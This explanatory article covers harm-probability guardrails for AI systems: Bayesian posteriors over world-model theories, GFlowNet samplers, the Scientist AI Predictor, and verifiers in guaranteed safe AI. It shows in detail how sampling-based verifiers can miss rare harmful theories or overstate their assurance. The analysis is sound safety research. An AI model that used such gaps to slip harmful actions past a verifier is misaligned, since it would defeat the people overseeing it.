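# Certified bounds and Monte Carlo estimates of harm probability from neural world models

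## What a harm probability from a neural world model is

A harm probability is the probability that an action will cause harm. In some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI), a separate program estimates this probability for each action an AI system proposes, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold.

Estimating the probability of harm requires a description of how the world works, called a world model. Engineers can write this description by hand for an aircraft controller, but not for a system that deals with people, markets or living organisms. The proposals therefore use a neural network to generate many possible explanations of the available data, and the harm probability is an average over what those explanations imply. The best-known advocate of this approach is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and scientific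 director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that works on safe-by-design AI.

### Theories and the posterior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of theories. A theory, written τ, is one complete hypothesis about how the world works. It assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm after a given action in given circumstances. Harm is a binary variable H, equal to 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Mathematically, any yes-or-no event can count as harm. Uncertainty about what "harm" means becomes part of the uncertainty about which theory is right.

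In the simplest case a theory gives the probability of each next state s′ after an action a in a state s, and a separate rule gives the probability that s′ is a harmful state. The harm probability under that theory adds up the two over all next states:

P(H = 1 | s, a, τ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, τ) · P(H = 1 | s′)

Before any data arrive, each theory has a prior probability. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post of February 2024, suggests a prior that favours short theories, for example one proportional to 2 to the power −L, where L is the length of the theory in bits. A theory that needs ten more bits than its rival then starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The data D reweight the theories by Bayes' rule:

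P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′)

The likelihood P(D | τ) measures how well theory τ accounts for the data D, and the denominator sums over all theories. The result is the posterior, the probability of each theory given the data.

Bengio argues for keeping a whole distribution over models, rather than one well-fitting model, because several causal models can fit the same observations equally well, even with unlimited data. Ordinary training selects one of them and ignores the rest. If that model is wrong about a dangerous action, the network will be confidently wrong, and its fit to past data won't reveal the error.

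### Harm under one theory, average harm and true harm

When there are several theories, "the probability of harm" can mean more than one thing. Suppose an AI system that runs a city's waterworks proposes switching to a new disinfectant, and only three theories are consistent with the data.

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability after the switch | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the disinfectant reacts with nothing in the pipes | 0.90 | 1 in 100 million | 0.000000009 |
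| B: it slowly attacks the pipe coating | 0.09 | 1 in a million | 0.00000009 |
| C: it dissolves lead from the old pipes | 0.01 | 1 in 5 | 0.002 |

The third column gives the harm probability under each theory. Average harm is the sum of the last column, about 0.002, and nearly all of it comes from theory C. True harm is the harm probability under the correct theory, which is unknown. Average harm overstates true harm by a factor of 200,000 if A is correct and understates it by a factor of 100 if C is correct.

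A guardrail with a threshold of one in a million would block the switch. If further data lowers C's posterior to one in a million and raises B's to just under 0.1, the average harm probability drops to about 0.3 in a million and the guardrail allows the switch. But if C is correct, the true harm probability is still 1 in 5, about 650,000 times the average. The average is so much lower because it weights C's prediction by C's posterior of one in a million.

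Bengio and colleagues make the same point with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. An equal vote misleads if most of the committee disagrees with that member about the harm. They therefore seek a bound on true harm from the most cautious of the plausible theories rather than from the average.

Their experiment compares average harm with true harm. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms of a simulated slot machine, which explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a limit. One guardrail rejects an arm when average harm exceeds a threshold. Another, the "cheating" guardrail, uses true harm, which only the experimenters know. With a strict threshold, no episodes ended in an explosion under the averaging guardrail, and almost none did under the cheating one. With looser thresholds, the machine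 exploded frequently under the averaging guardrail, and the agent generally earned less than it did under the cheating one. In this experiment, then, the averaging guardrail blocked some safe arms and allowed some unsafe ones.

### Sampling in place of enumeration

The slot machine has ten hidden yes-or-no properties, so there are 1,024 candidate theories, and a computer can update the probability of each one after every observation. This doesn't work in richer worlds. Even if a theory is only a diagram of which variables cause which, with no loops, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible theories for ten variables. Bengio wants theories to be computer programs of any length, and there are infinitely many of those.

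The denominator of Bayes' rule is hard to compute. A computer can often easily calculate the prior times the likelihood for one theory. But to turn that score into a probability, it must divide by the sum of the scores of all theories, and there are too many to score them all.

Statisticians have long avoided the sum by sampling. The classical method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves from theory to theory by small random changes, accepting or rejecting each change so that over a long run it visits every theory in proportion to its posterior probability. Each new problem needs another long run. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. Researchers train a neural network once to generate theories with roughly the right frequencies, and each draw then takes only a few passes through the network. Bengio sees generalization as a further advantage, because the network can use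 regularities among theories and doesn't have to encounter each one separately. A larger network and longer training also improve the approximation without any new data about the world.

The main example of such a neural sampler is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object in steps and is trained to produce finished objects with probability proportional to a score called the reward. In Bayesian work, the reward is the prior times the likelihood. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) describes this choice for causal graphs. The trained network samples graphs from an approximation to the posterior, whereas other methods would return a single best graph.

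The waterworks example shows the mechanism. Let the scores of theories A, B and C be 18, 1.8 and 0.2 in an arbitrary unit. A total flow of 20 starts at an empty theory and divides, like water, at each choice the network can make. The first choice is whether the disinfectant reacts with anything. The "no" branch carries 18 and leads to A. The "yes" branch carries 2 and divides again, with 1.8 going to the coating (B) and 0.2 to the lead (C). At each fork, the network picks a branch with probability equal to the flow through that branch divided by the flow into the fork. It therefore reaches C with probability 2/20 × 0.2/2 = 0.01, which equals C's posterior in the table.

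The network starts with incorrect flows and learns the right ones during training. It builds theories, computes the score of each finished one, and adjusts its parameters so that the flow into every fork matches the flow out and the flow into every finished theory matches its score. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) gives the general result that when the flows are consistent everywhere, the flow at the starting point equals the sum of all scores (here 20), and the network samples each object with probability equal to its score divided by that sum. The network therefore samples with the right probabilities without anyone having to calculate the denominator by adding up all the scores.

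"Everywhere" is a strong condition that real training only approaches. The network draws theories from a distribution q that resembles the posterior P but does not equal it, and q may leave out some plausible theories altogether. The samplers are also still under development. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026), for instance, analyses the limitations of samplers whose next step depends only on the object built so far, and proposes an algorithm that takes account of the path taken to build it.

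Given a sampler, the harm estimate is easy to state. Draw k theories, compute the harm probability of the action under each, and take the mean:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ P(H = 1 | action, τᵢ), for i = 1 to k

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning it is computed from random draws. With a perfect sampler, the estimate would approach average harm as k grew, but not true harm, because drawing more theories adds no evidence about which one is correct.

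### The Predictor and the Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into a concrete design called Scientist AI. Its basic unit is a statement that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Given a context and a statement, a neural network called the Predictor estimates the statement's posterior probability. The training data distinguish facts from claims. A text in which someone asserts that a chemical is safe is treated as evidence that the person made the assertion. The statement "the chemical is safe" remains latent, meaning that nobody has observed directly whether it is true, and the Predictor must estimate its probability.

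The Predictor can answer directly, by outputting a number, or through a slower process of sampling and averaging. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct answer to the fast, intuitive "system 1" thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and they expect it to be brittle in unfamiliar situations. For the slower "system 2" answer, another trained model, the Explainer, samples a small set of latent statements that bear on the question. The Predictor supplies the probabilities of those statements and of the answer given whether they are true or false. The system repeats this with other sets and averages the results.

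For the waterworks, the Explainer might propose "the old pipes contain lead" and "the disinfectant dissolves lead". Suppose the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.1 to the first statement, 0.1 to the second given the first, and 0.2 to harm given both. This line of reasoning then adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the harm probability, the same amount as theory C in the table.

The Explainer exists to save computation, because averaging over every latent statement that might matter is infeasible. It does not decide what is true. Its output is only a fragment of a theory. In the paper's formal model, a full theory is a causal model, a program that supplies a mechanism for every statement in the language, and a handful of latent statements covers a tiny part of that. If no sampled set mentions a hazard, that hazard can affect the estimate only through the Predictor's direct judgement, which the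 slower answer was supposed to improve on.

The guardrail in this design compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the predicted probability if it withholds the answer. It blocks the release if releasing would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount. A rise from one in a million to two in a million increases the log-odds by about 0.69, as does a rise from 10% to about 18%. The guardrail treats these two cases alike, whereas an absolute limit of one in a million on the harm probability would block both. To convert between the two kinds of threshold, a designer needs to know the probability of harm if the system withholds the answer.

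The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor whose errors across many questions combine to let a harmful plan through, which is a different danger from a wrong estimate on a single action. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary errors from too little data or computing power, or corrections for finite samples. It also measures safety against the posterior rather than the unknown truth, which in the waterworks example means average harm rather than true harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the public announcement of the paper, acknowledges this and describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. But a guardrail that has to pass or block one action depends on one number, and the theorem doesn't bound the error in that number.

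### A verifier with a limit of one in a million

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) presents a framework that requires such a bound. It defines "guaranteed safe AI" as systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three parts. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system, or one of its actions, against the specification and issues the guarantee.

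A neural sampler of theories fits this framework as a world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues list generative flow networks among the ways to build one. In the waterworks case, the specification would be the definition of H and the highest harm probability the city will accept. The verifier, which has the hardest task, may deliver a formal proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, the framework also allows an estimate of an upper bound that converges as computing power grows, although its 0-to-10 scale of verifiers places sound bounds near the top. Every guarantee holds relative to the world model, so a proof about a world model that leaves out theory C offers no protection against lead in the water.

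Bengio's 2024 post describes two routes a verifier might take. In both, the verifier looks for a plausible theory under which the action does serious harm. Such a theory has a large entry in the last column of the table, where its posterior is multiplied by its harm probability. In the Monte Carlo route, a neural network samples theories, more often choosing those that would explain harm if it occurred. The verifier then computes a confidence interval around the estimated safety probability and makes a suitably conservative decision.

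The post then names an alternative that would be "even better": a neural network constructs a mathematical proof that no such theory exists. One form of proof is a branch-and-bound certificate. Branch and bound divides the space of theories into regions and computes, for each region, a ceiling that no theory inside it can exceed. Regions with a low enough ceiling need no more work, and the procedure splits the others and tries again. If every region ends up below the threshold, the search has covered all theories without examining them one at a time. Bengio credits this approach to David Dalrymple, a collaborator at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. (A ceiling on each theory's product is not yet a ceiling on their sum, which is average harm, so the certificate must fit the quantity in the specification.)

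The post states a preference for proof but does not work out how much is lost by settling for samples. To make the question definite, suppose a verifier may allow an action only after establishing that the action's harm probability is at most one in a million. The verifier has a trained sampler and can compute the harm probability under any theory the sampler produces.

Ten draws from the table's posterior for the waterworks would miss theory C about 90% of the time. The estimate would then be at or below the limit of one in a million, although the average harm probability is 2,000 times that limit. A few hundred more draws would almost certainly include C, which has 1% of the posterior. But a theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 100,000 would be missed by a thousand draws from a perfect sampler 99% of the time. If that theory makes harm certain, it alone puts the average at ten times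 the limit.

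## Point estimates, confidence bounds and sound bounds

Before allowing an action, a verifier must establish that the action's average harm, μ, is no greater than a threshold θ, here one in a million. Because μ is unknown, the verifier computes another number and compares it with θ. How strongly the comparison supports μ ≤ θ depends on how the computed number relates to μ.

| Kind of number | Relation to μ | What a verifier may conclude if the number is below θ |
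|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | None stated | Nothing about μ |
| Convergent estimate | For any margin ε, the estimate eventually comes within ε of μ and stays there, but nobody knows when | Nothing about μ at the moment the computation stops |
| Confidence bound | Whatever μ is, the procedure yields a number at or above μ with probability at least 1 − δ | Either μ ≤ θ, or an event of probability at most δ has occurred |
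| Sound upper bound | A proof shows that the number is at or above μ | μ ≤ θ |

The labels depend on what somebody has proved about a number, not on how it was calculated. The mean of k sampled harm probabilities is a point estimate until someone works out its error. If someone proves that the mean lies within ε of μ, then the mean plus ε is a sound upper bound from the same draws. The four kinds of number would still differ if the neural sampler were perfect, with its distribution q equal to the posterior P.

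### Why a point estimate cannot be a premise

A proof that an action stays within the limit θ derives μ ≤ θ from two premises, μ ≤ U and U ≤ θ. If an estimate replaces U, the first premise becomes "μ is roughly equal to the estimate", so μ could exceed θ even when the estimate is below it. The estimate may well be close to μ, but the proof would need a numerical bound on the error as a premise, and a point estimate doesn't provide one.

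A Monte Carlo mean is unbiased, meaning that the estimates average to exactly μ over all the sets of draws a perfect sampler might produce. But the verifier has only one set of draws, and the estimate from that set can be far from μ. Suppose again that a theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 100,000 makes harm certain, and that every other theory rules harm out. Then μ is ten times the limit. About 99% of sets of 1,000 draws miss the theory, giving an estimate of zero, and the verifier would allow the action. In the other 1%, the estimate is at least 1 in 1,000, which is at least 100 times μ.

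Convergence guarantees that an estimate will eventually get close to its limit, but not how soon. For example, a sequence of estimates could be zero for the first trillion steps and ten in a million ever after. It converges to ten in a million, but a verifier that stops within the first trillion steps sees only zeros. Estimates from independent draws from a known distribution are extremely unlikely to behave this badly, but that is because the draws are independent, not because the estimates converge. Independence also makes a confidence bound possible.

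Bengio's stated objective is for safety guarantees to converge to an exact upper bound on risk as computing power and learning methods improve. Whether such a guarantee is usable before it converges depends on whether it approaches that bound from above or below. In the waterworks example, suppose the verifier examines theories one at a time, starting with A and B. The sum of posterior times harm over these two is about 0.1 in a million, well under the limit. Adding more theories can only raise this sum, so it is a lower bound on μ and cannot justify allowing an action.

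Suppose the verifier also counts the unexamined 1% of the posterior as certain harm. The total is then about 0.01, far above the limit, and can only fall as the verifier examines more theories. Once it has examined theory C, the rising and falling totals both equal the average harm of about 0.002. If the verifier stops before then, it can rely only on the falling total. To compute that total, it must know how much of the posterior remains unexamined, which can't be worked out from a list of sampled theories.

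### Carrying the failure chance into the conclusion

Under the theorem for a confidence bound, the sampling procedure has probability at most δ of producing a set of draws that puts U below μ. This probability is taken over all the sets of draws the sampler might have produced. Once the draws are made, U is a fixed number, and the theorem does not determine whether it is at least μ.

People are apt to drop δ at this point. A statistician reports an upper bound of 0.8 in a million at 95% confidence, an engineer enters 0.8 in a million into the verifier, and a one-in-twenty chance of error has vanished from the argument. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the verifier allows an action whenever U ≤ θ. If μ ≤ θ, allowing the action leads to harm with probability at most θ. If μ > θ, the verifier allows the action only when U has come out below μ. This happens with probability at most δ,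 and harm may then be certain. In both cases:

P(the verifier allows the action and harm follows) ≤ max(θ, δ)

With δ at 5%, the right-hand side is 5%, and the threshold of one in a million doesn't affect it. An action certain to do harm could pass one time in twenty. For the guarantee to be as strong as one in a million, δ must also be one in a million or less, which takes more samples. The inequality covers a single action, and the chances of failure add up over many actions.

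### The verifier scale and the definition of guaranteed safe AI

Level 0 of Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier scale offers no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 cover testing, ranging from improvised trials to white-box fuzzing, in which a tool inspects the system's internal states while searching for inputs that cause failures. The levels above 5 offer stronger assurance.

| Level | Guarantee |
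|---|---|
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | As level 6, but the search starts where problems seem most likely |
| 8 | As level 7, with a formula for how much of the state space the verifier has covered at a given time |
| 9 | A sound bound: the true probability of failure is at most the verifier's figure |
| 10 | A sound bound whose proof is short enough for people to read and check |

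Levels 6 and 7 are convergent estimates, and levels 9 and 10 are sound bounds. Confidence bounds have no level of their own but come closest to level 8, which also holds after a finite run and quantifies the remaining uncertainty. However, level 8 measures that uncertainty as the share of the input space left unexplored. This share is not itself a harm probability, because even if only 1% of inputs are unexplored, they could include all the harmful ones.

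Strong guarantees, according to the paper, require level 8, 9 or 10. Its definition of guaranteed safe AI is wider. It sets one condition for each of the three parts:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a proof certificate, a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee "or other comparable assurance".
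- The world model covers all future effects that matter to the specification, and errs on the cautious side where feasible.

Level 6 provides an asymptotic guarantee, so a system can count as guaranteed safe without having what the same paper calls a strong guarantee.

The two passages are compatible if they serve different purposes. The definition describes a family of research programmes. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio that ranges from tests that take little effort to ambitious proofs, because nobody knows how soon dangerous systems will arrive. Converging estimates are their fallback, including for behaviour that researchers can't define formally. A convergent method arguably belongs in that portfolio because, unlike a fixed set of tests, it improves with more computing power.

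However, using the wide definition to decide whether to permit an action undermines the paper's own argument against testing. Dalrymple and colleagues object that red-teamers, who try to provoke failures in a model, can miss serious ones. A level 6 verifier that stops after a week has also checked only a finite number of cases, and its guarantee doesn't cover the rest.

The formal version of the definition, in an appendix, is even looser. It defines a verifier as an algorithm that "computes or estimates" a safety value, with no limit on the estimate's error. The verifier may use random numbers, but the definition has no place to record δ. It may also run forever, producing one set of possible values after another. As printed, the definition requires each set to contain the earlier ones, which would make the answers vaguer over time. Dalrymple and colleagues presumably meant the reverse. Shrinking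 sets would give a usable guarantee at every moment if each one provably contained the true value, which the definition doesn't require.

The word "verification" doesn't necessarily imply a bound either. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, defines it as providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. A bare estimate could pass for a quantitative justification. A verifier with a limit of one in a million on a single action needs at least level 8, and a stated δ if its method relies on random draws.

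### Randomized primality testing

Sampling can come very close to proof. The best-known example is the Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to check whether a large number is prime. *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (Rabin, 1980) bases the test on a condition that Gary Miller had found.

The modern version of the test takes an odd number n and writes n − 1 as 2ᵉ · d, with d odd. It picks a random base b between 1 and n − 1 and computes the remainder of bᵈ after division by n. It then squares this remainder e − 1 times, taking the remainder after division by n each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, b is called a witness and proves that n is composite, or not prime.

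The number n = 65 is composite (5 × 13), and n − 1 = 2⁶ · 1. Base 2 gives the remainders 2, 4, 16, 61, 16 and 61. The first is not 1 and none of them is 64, so 2 is a witness. Base 8 gives 8 and then 64, so 65 passes the round with that base. It passes with only 6 of the 64 possible bases.

Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three-quarters of the bases are witnesses. Such a number therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/4, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/4²⁰, about one in 10¹². These bounds hold for each number individually, not just on average. The three-quarters figure can hardly be improved, because only 75.13% of the bases are witnesses for the composite number 652,969,351.

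This is a confidence statement. As Rabin explains, it describes the procedure, which on average makes no more than one mistake in 2¹⁰⁰ applications. A number that has passed 50 rounds does not have a probability of 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰ of being prime, because it either is prime or isn't. Rabin adds that passing the test does not prove that the number is prime.

Randomized primality testing works for several reasons that don't apply to harm estimates. The most important is the gap between primes, which have no witnesses, and composite numbers, for which at least three-quarters of the possible draws are witnesses. For harmful actions, there is no such minimum on the share of draws that reveal the harm. An action can exceed the limit because one theory, with a posterior probability of two in a million, predicts certain harm. Each draw then has a two-in-a-million chance of revealing the danger, and 20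 draws miss it 99.996% of the time.

Anyone can confirm that n is composite by repeating the witness calculation, but a sampled theory that predicts harm does not settle the value of μ in this way. How much the theory adds to μ depends on its posterior probability, and computing that requires the sum over all theories that sampling was meant to avoid.

The error bound also depends on how the samples are drawn. A computer with a good random number generator can pick bases uniformly, but nobody has a comparable assurance that a neural sampler picks theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities. A primality test can fail when its bases are not picked at random. The software library GNU GMP started its random number generator in the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number under test. In *Prime and Prejudice* (2018), Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues constructed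 a 1,024-bit composite number that always passed up to 15 rounds of the library's test, its recommended minimum.

OpenSSL, another widely used library, picked its bases at random but chose the number of rounds from a calculation about randomly generated numbers. If such a number passes, the chance that it is composite is below 2⁻⁸⁰. When an attacker supplies the number, the relevant probability is the chance that a composite number passes. Albrecht and colleagues built 2,048-bit composites that passed with probability 1/16, the upper bound that Rabin's theorem gives for two rounds. Like OpenSSL's figure, a harm estimator's average accuracy over typical actions gives no assurance about the particular action under review.

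### The debate on probabilistic proofs

Mathematicians don't accept a Miller–Rabin result as establishing that a number is prime, however many rounds the number has passed. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in a 1997 article that they have no good epistemic reason for this refusal, meaning one based on finding truth and avoiding error. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a mailing-list message, he was inclined to think that results confirmed this way belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

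Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, compares the Miller–Rabin test with trial division, which divides n by every number up to its square root. Trial division gives a deductive proof, but for large n it takes vastly more arithmetic, and each extra step could introduce an error. The Miller–Rabin test adds the risk of unlucky draws, but further rounds can make that risk arbitrarily small. Its total risk of a wrong answer can therefore be lower than that of trial division. Published proofs can also contain errors, and the mistake in one supposed proof of the four-colour conjecture went unnoticed for eleven years.

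Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, concedes these points but argues that deductive proofs differ in being transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced by considering the steps, without trusting whoever wrote them. A published list of bases for which a number passed a primality test is not transferable, because readers must trust that the bases were chosen at random. Up to a quarter of a composite number's bases may fail to reveal that it is composite, so an author could select a hundred of these and present them as random. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, acknowledges that his earlier argument considered only the goals of individual mathematicians, whereas transferability benefits the community.

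Jackson (2009) replies in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that readers can rerun the test with their own random numbers. Easwaran had already considered this, and in his view rerunning the test reproduces an experiment, as natural scientists do, but doesn't transfer the original proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that parties with little trust in one another can check, as the parties to nuclear treaties do. Suppose a developer publishes ten million sampled theories, none of which predicts harm. The developer could have run the sampler many times and published only the most favourable run. A regulator could repeat the sampling, as Jackson suggests, but would need the network and the computing power. If the developer publishes a proof certificate instead, the regulator can check the steps, however the developer found the proof.

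Hamami defends the mathematicians on other grounds in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*. If someone could know that n is prime because it passed the test, they could deduce, and so know, that any untried base is a non-witness. This resembles knowing before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose, and most epistemologists deny that anyone can know that from the odds alone. This is a serious argument against calling the result knowledge, but it has less force against a verifier, whose specification already tolerates a small probability of harm. If δ is small enough, the verifier doesn't need knowledge in this sense.

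The whole debate concerns methods with a proven error rate. Hamami's definition of a probabilistic proof requires a bound on the error probability. Easwaran uses such a bound to distinguish primality testing from the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture has held in millions of tested cases, but nobody can quantify how likely that would be if it were false. A harm estimate without an error bound has the same limitation, so Fallis's argument, even if it is entirely right, supports confidence bounds but not point estimates.

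### Engineering estimates

An engineer might object that this standard would stop all engineering, because nobody has an unconditional bound on the failure rate of a bridge or an aircraft. Engineers estimate the rate, add a margin and build. Even a verifier's sound bound holds only relative to a world model, which itself depends on estimates.

It matters how the estimates enter the argument. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to failures of its components. If each of two redundant components fails with probability at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, then both fail with probability at most 1/n², or one in a million when n = 1,000. The component figures may come from tests, but they enter the calculation as upper bounds, and the independence assumption is explicit, so anyone can challenge it. If the failures are not independent,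 the guaranteed bound on a joint failure rises to one in a thousand. With point estimates for the components instead of upper bounds, the result could be too high or too low even if the failures were independent.

The simplest example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a road test, is weaker than it sounds. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would pass this test 37% of the time. The bound's failure chance δ is therefore 0.37, which "probably" leaves unstated. They also warn that the inference may no longer hold if, for instance, human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

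Engineers have also had failures to learn from. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, which left no doubt that something was wrong with the estimates. The rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which Dalrymple and colleagues credit to a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering. If a verifier puts an action's harm probability at one in a million when it is actually ten in a million, there is no such clear evidence of the error. Someone would have to repeat the action about 100,000 times to expect a single case of harm, and even one case would be unacceptable if the harm is a catastrophe.

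Point estimates are still useful to a verifier. An estimate above the threshold can be reason enough to block an action or examine it more closely, because blocking an action involves no claim that μ ≤ θ. A verifier can also use estimates to decide which actions are worth the computation needed for a bound.

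## How many samples a given confidence requires

Suppose that the neural sampler is perfect, so that its distribution q equals the posterior P, and that its draws are independent. No trained network meets this standard, but the assumption isolates the number of draws a verifier needs to get a confidence bound on average harm, μ, at or below the threshold θ of one in a million.

In the simplest procedure, the verifier draws a theory from the posterior, computes the probability of harm that the theory gives the action, and uses that probability to simulate one outcome, harm or no harm. The chance that a draw is harmful is therefore exactly μ. N draws behave like N tosses of a coin that lands on "harm" with unknown probability μ, and the verifier must bound μ from the number of harmful draws, x.

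### Hoeffding, Chernoff and Clopper–Pearson

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any independent values between 0 and 1. If μ̂ is the mean of N such values, each with expected value μ, then for any margin ε:

P(μ − μ̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the confidence bound μ̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). The margin added to μ̂ does not depend on the results of the draws. This is reasonable when about half the draws are harmful, since the results vary most then, but it requires far more draws than necessary when harm is rare. Even if no draw is harmful, lowering the bound to one in a million at δ = 0.01 takes ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹²), or about 2.3 × 10¹², draws.

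The Chernoff bound in relative-entropy form has the same conditions but takes account of the low variability near zero. For any a below μ:

P(μ̂ ≤ a) ≤ exp(−N · kl(a, μ)), where kl(a, μ) = a ln(a/μ) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − μ))

The relative entropy kl(a, μ) measures how easily N draws distinguish a coin with probability μ from one with probability a. The confidence bound is the largest u for which N · kl(μ̂, u) is at most ln(1/δ). This bound is tighter than Hoeffding's because the exponent is larger in magnitude. For a = 0 and μ = 10⁻⁶, the relative entropy is about 10⁻⁶, while the corresponding term in Hoeffding's inequality is 2 × 10⁻¹².

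The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an inequality. It requires independent yes-or-no draws with the same probability of harm, and a number of draws fixed in advance. The bound U is the value of μ at which x or fewer harmful draws would have probability δ:

Σ C(N, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ, for i = 0 to x

If x = 0, the sum has a single term, (1 − U)ᴺ = δ, and the solution is

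U = 1 − δ^(1/N)

The Chernoff bound gives the same value in this case. For small U, it is close to ln(1/δ)/N, so a verifier that sees no harmful draws needs about ln(1/δ)/θ draws in total. At δ = 0.01 and θ = one in a million, the exact figure is 4,605,168, which is 500,000 times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires. Reducing δ to one in a million only triples the number of draws, to 13.8 million, while reducing θ to one in ten million at δ = 0.01 requires ten times as many.

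The gap between the methods is much smaller for ordinary probabilities. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs and Clopper–Pearson requires at most 9,701, according to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024).

If one processor takes a second per draw, 4.6 million draws take 53 days, or a little over an hour on a thousand processors. At the same speed, the number of draws that Hoeffding's inequality requires would take one processor 73,000 years.

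The earlier limit of max(θ, δ) on the chance that the verifier allows an action and harm follows is pessimistic for a verifier that allows an action only after zero harmful draws, because a very dangerous action will almost certainly produce at least one. If the action causes harm with probability μ, the chance that it passes N draws and then does harm is μ(1 − μ)ᴺ, which never exceeds about 1/(2.718 · N). This bound is 0.08 in a million with 4.6 million draws, and only 368,000 draws are enough to hold it to one in a million. But an action with μ exactly at the threshold would pass the 368,000-draw test 69% of the time, and one at five times the threshold would pass 16% of the time. The shorter test therefore limits how often the whole procedure ends in harm, but it does not show that the action just allowed is within the threshold. The verifier in the running example has to show this, so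 it needs the 4.6 million draws.

### The cost of letting safe actions through

A verifier could satisfy all of these bounds by blocking every action. To be useful, it must also allow most actions that are within the limit, and the test that requires zero harmful draws does this poorly. If μ is half the threshold, the chance that all 4.6 million draws are harmless is (1 − θ/2)ᴺ, which is about the square root of δ, or 10%, so the verifier wrongly blocks such an action 90% of the time.

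The remedy is to allow some harmful draws and take more draws in total. The tests in the table all have δ = 0.01, and the Clopper–Pearson formula gives the number of draws for each.

| Harmful draws tolerated | Draws needed | Chance of passing if μ is half the threshold | Chance of passing if μ is a tenth of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 million | 10% | 63% |
| 2 | 8.4 million | 21% | 95% |
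| 10 | 20.1 million | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 39.3 million | 90% | over 99.9% |

A usable test needs about 39 million draws if the actions of interest have half the permitted harm probability, and about 8 million if they have a tenth of it. The verifier has to choose the row before it starts. If it runs the first test, gets a harmful draw and moves on to the next row with the same draws, the action has several chances to pass, and the total probability of wrongly allowing it exceeds 1%.

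A sequential test can reduce the number of draws needed. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses after every draw and stops once the evidence for one is strong enough. Here the hypotheses are that μ equals the threshold and that μ equals half the threshold. With the error rates in the table's last row, Wald's formulas give an average of about 25 million draws for an action at half the threshold and about 12 million for one exactly at the threshold.

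### Why plain draws cannot do much better

A few thousand draws are too few for any statistical method that relies on the draws alone, and the proof is short.

A rule can allow or block the action based on N theories drawn from the posterior. It may use the full content of each theory, its exact harm probability and random numbers. Suppose that the posterior, P₀, contains no theory that predicts harm, and that any such rule allows the action with probability β. A second posterior adds one theory, τ*, under which harm is certain. It gives τ* a probability s slightly above θ and scales down the probabilities of the other theories so that the total is still 1. The average harm probability is then s, which exceeds the limit θ, so the rule must allow the action with probability at most δ.

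But with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, none of the N draws is τ*. In that event the draws follow exactly the same distribution as under P₀, and the rule, which cannot tell the difference, allows the action with probability β. Its overall chance of allowing the action is therefore at least β(1 − s)ᴺ. This has to be no more than δ for every s above θ, which gives

N ≥ ln(β/δ) / (−ln(1 − θ)) ≈ ln(β/δ)/θ

A rule that always allows a perfectly safe action has β = 1 and needs at least 4.6 million draws at δ = 0.01, the same as before. A rule that allows perfectly safe actions only half the time still needs 3.9 million. Stopping early doesn't help, because the inequality also holds when N is the average number of draws the rule takes before allowing a safe action.

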